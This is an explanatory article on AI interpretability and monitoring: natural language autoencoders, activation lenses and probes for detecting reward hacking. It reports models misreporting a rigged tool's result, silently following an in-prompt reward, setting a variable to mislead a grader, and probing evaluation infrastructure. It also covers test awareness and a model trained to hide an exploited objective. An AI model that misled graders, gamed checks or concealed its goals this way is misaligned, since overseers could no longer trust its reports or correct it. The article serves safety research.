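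The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, sees a similar decline. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They write that the monitor is often another language model that reads an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. Such a monitor has no access to reasoning that occurs only in the agent's activations.

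White-box monitors might fill part of that gap, but UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are still poorly understood. This applies to methods that read activations.

Anthropic already uses such methods in audits before release. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model reasons about being graded at a significant rate and doesn't always say so in its text.

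### Turning an activation into text

A probe needs labels, so a developer must suspect a problem before looking for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes an activation in ordinary English without anyone choosing what to look for. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from the description alone. If the prediction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

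Both start as copies of the model under study, and the researchers train them as follows:

1. **Record.** They take the activation h of one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. **Describe.** The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers put the activation, multiplied by a constant, in its place. The verbaliser then writes a few short paragraphs, z.
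3. **Reconstruct.** The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and nothing else. A learned map turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate, ĥ.
4. **Update.** The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a smaller error.

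The quantity that both try to reduce is the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with that of always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so they did not capture 20% to 40% of the variance.

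Training from plain copies didn't work, because the verbaliser had never been given an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning began. This step teaches the verbaliser to write what another model guessed from the text, and the researchers acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases.

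The error measure does not require the descriptions to be true or readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

They also tested whether the descriptions included information the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation when the text implies it. Scores on five such tests improved during training for three Claude models, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 per cent on one test for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. The researchers point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five. The results are therefore evidence that NLAs improve with training, but not that they reveal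 more than the text does.

### The tool that returned 492

Some of the most useful examples come from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem using a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

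The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output.

The agreement between the two methods is fairly good evidence that the model had settled on its answer in advance. Its answer of 491 was correct and the tool's output was wrong, so this isn't evidence of a bad calculation. The problem is that the model's reply would lead a user to think the tool had confirmed the answer. A program that compares the tool's output with the reply would catch this without reading activations. The researchers found the behaviour by automated testing, and the NLA then helped to explain it.

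A second case looks more like a learned shortcut. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model had assumed the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some training prompts had been translated into English while their responses were left in the original language, and they found such pairs in the data.

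A model trained on such pairs could lower its error by guessing the original language from small oddities in the English. That rule works on the faulty examples but fails elsewhere. A probe wouldn't have helped at that stage because no researcher had thought to label it.

### A reward in the prompt

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an artificial test that closely resembles the hint experiments. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. When they added to its instructions a line of code that awarded 0.2 points for an even number, it almost always gave an even number, without ever mentioning the reward.

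The NLA's descriptions did mention the reward. To test whether this information affected the answer, the researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, and used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions back into activations. The difference between the two gives a steering direction Δ, which they added to the activation of a single token in the instructions:

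h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the edit. Odd answers became more common than with a random direction, and every reply was still a number. The edit changed the description's information about the reward, not which number to give, so it probably did more than make a particular word more likely. This supports the third kind of claim about a monitor, that the representation causes the behaviour.

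However, small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus picks an even number, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the effect through the public version of the model. As with any hint, removing the line of code would also reveal its influence without an NLA.

### Invented details

The verbaliser's most serious limitation is that it makes things up. For example, it claimed that a text about Korean historical records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check many of the verbaliser's claims against the original texts. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

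A claim that recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens is more likely to be true, so the researchers give such claims more weight. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true.

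These checks work only for claims about the text. A claim that the model suspects a test can't be checked against anything. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, and it may infer more than the activation contains. For example, if an activation shows only that a prompt looks like an exam question, the verbaliser could add that the model thinks someone is testing it, because the two ideas often go together. A linear probe can mistake one property for another, but it can't add inferences of this kind.

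A description that is wrong about the text may also still be right about the activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description about dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The paper calls this description implausible but not false, because nobody can rule out that the model's activations had something to do with dogs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues indirectly tested one kind of unverifiable claim, that a model is aware of being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if the description of at least one token showed it. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions met this criterion, and both were about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses met it, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text.

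With only 50 control sessions, the rate in ordinary use could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so a result just above 5 per cent means little. Two other results are more convincing. Steering the model towards or away from awareness moved the NLA's measure in the expected direction. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic either lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

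In one evaluation, which tests whether the model will resort to blackmail, the NLA found awareness less often than it appeared in the text. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it, so an NLA can miss something the model has just stated openly. With the rigged tool, the descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the answer. The researchers conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They may be right, but because an NLA can miss so much, the lack of earlier mentions is weak evidence that the model had no plan.

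Another obstacle is the amount of compute NLAs require. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token response takes five million tokens of output. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer responses, and coding agents often produce more than 10,000 tokens. When an NLA was trained for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

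Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, should take much less compute to run because it is a single linear map for each layer. It is meant to read out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a matrix showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly, and the J-lens averages Jacobians over many tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some tokens give very noisy matrices, which spoil the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a matrix to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it was better than the J-lens at finding the intermediate values in a model's reasoning.

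For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the intermediate value would be Texas. Finding it would suggest that the model had performed the intermediate step, but the model might still have produced the answer directly, without using that value. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

### Coding agents that pass the tests

Coding agents write and run programs with little supervision, and developers often judge their work by automatic tests. A program that passes the tests usually solves the task, but not always. Suppose an agent has to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, and the tests use three lists. The agent could store the three expected answers and return the matching one. The program would pass every test but fail on a fourth list. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward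 hacking.

Activations might help show why a model wrote a piece of code, as in an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros, which are shorthand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway, and also set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". According to the NLA's descriptions, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce, the model was thinking about a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead it. Its written output mentioned neither the grader nor the attempt to mislead it. A search for macros would have found the broken rule, but not the variable's purpose. It is hard to check whether the NLA described that purpose correctly.

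Cheating can also go beyond the code an agent submits. UK AISI describes a cyber-security evaluation that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the evaluation's infrastructure, and set off a security alert. AISI uses an automatic monitor to count cheating attempts in such evaluations, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts.

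In July 2026, a researcher tested whether probes could detect reward hacking while a model was learning it, using arithmetic in place of code. The researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a tiny model by current standards, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to strings of additions and subtractions. The program that checked the answers was deliberately flawed so that it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. For 25 − 12 − 18, it would accept both the correct answer, −5, and 55.

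At first the model never gave the wrong answer that the checker accepted, so training could not reinforce it. The researcher then made cheating easier by printing that answer in the prompt as the result of an earlier attempt, adding a solved example that copied it, and lengthening the sums to eight terms. Within about five training steps, the model's real accuracy fell from 64 per cent to zero and it copied the wrong answer every time.

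The researcher trained linear probes to tell cheating responses from honest ones, and kept the prompts used for testing separate from those used for training. The AUROCs were:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the whole response | 0.998 |
| Probe on the first few tokens of the response | 0.996 |
| Size of the answer | 0.98 |
| Model's own output probability | 0.91 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.565 |
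| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.54 |

The best probe was almost perfect, but comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every case. The size of the answer worked nearly as well, because ignoring minus signs makes the result larger. Even the probe on the first few tokens gave no useful warning, since a cheating response is only a few tokens long and those tokens contain the answer.

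Before the response began, the probe performed barely better than chance. The researcher interprets this as evidence that the model decides to copy only as it writes. Random sampling of the model's answers could also explain the result. The same prompt produces the same activations each time, so if a prompt sometimes leads to cheating and sometimes to an honest answer, no probe on the prompt can distinguish the two cases.

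A second experiment was meant to produce cheating that was harder to detect. The checker required at least four lines of working but didn't check whether they were correct. The model could have written plausible steps and then copied the number, but cheating peaked at 6 per cent and then disappeared, while real accuracy rose from 78 to 91 per cent. Honest working earned the same reward and the model already did it often, so training reinforced it.

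In this setup, cheating was either obvious from the output or absent. However, the evidence comes from single training runs of one small model. A more capable model might well try disguised cheating often enough for training to reinforce it, and the behaviour of Mythos Preview suggests this is a realistic concern.

### Where a probe could still help

A probe is most likely to help when the work can't be checked quickly. The researcher suggests tasks in which a learned model assigns the reward because no program can compute the right answer. Some coding tasks fall in between. Hidden tests can expose hard-coded answers, but someone has to write them, and they don't cover everything an agent might do. They also run only after the code is written, whereas a probe can run at every step and might raise an alarm before the agent acts.

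Testing this would require cases of known cheating that are hard to detect with a text monitor. Developers could give an agent many tasks with the same weakness in the visible tests, and use hidden tests to label which solutions exploited it. Every task should contain the weakness, because if only the cheating cases did, a probe could succeed by detecting the opportunity to cheat. Developers should compare the probe with a text monitor trained on the same labels and given the code and the chain of thought, because a trained text monitor matched the probe on mathematics in the hint experiments.

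Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor unreliable, and UK AISI lists this problem for lie detectors as an open research question.

### Usefulness as the standard

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and now judges its work mainly by practical results. The team chooses problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, prefers those where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress with empirical feedback.

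The case for this approach is that an explanation of a model can be convincing without helping anyone do anything. A concrete task lets researchers compare an elaborate method with a simple one. The arithmetic probe added nothing by that standard, regardless of its AUROC, because comparing two numbers was easier and more accurate.

The standard is harder to apply to discovery. Nobody could have measured in advance how useful it would be to learn that Opus 4.6 mistook some English speakers for Russians. A team working only on tasks with a clear score might miss such findings. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made discovery itself the task.

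They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. The model was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score responses during training. It was then trained to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause of this behavior.

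Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing any training data. Typically, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found NLA descriptions identifying this as a known bias of reward models. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected those habits.

When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. The choice of layer mattered too. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a relevant feature, while reward models never appeared in the output of NLAs trained on a later layer.

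It is also unclear where the successful descriptions came from. The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the invented study. It may have decoded the idea of a reward-model bias from the activation, or it may have detected only something about chocolate there and filled in the rest from its weights. The clue would be useful to an auditor either way, but only the first explanation would show that the model represented the bias when it wrote the recipe. Giving the same activations to a verbaliser that had never been trained on the documents would help distinguish the two explanations.
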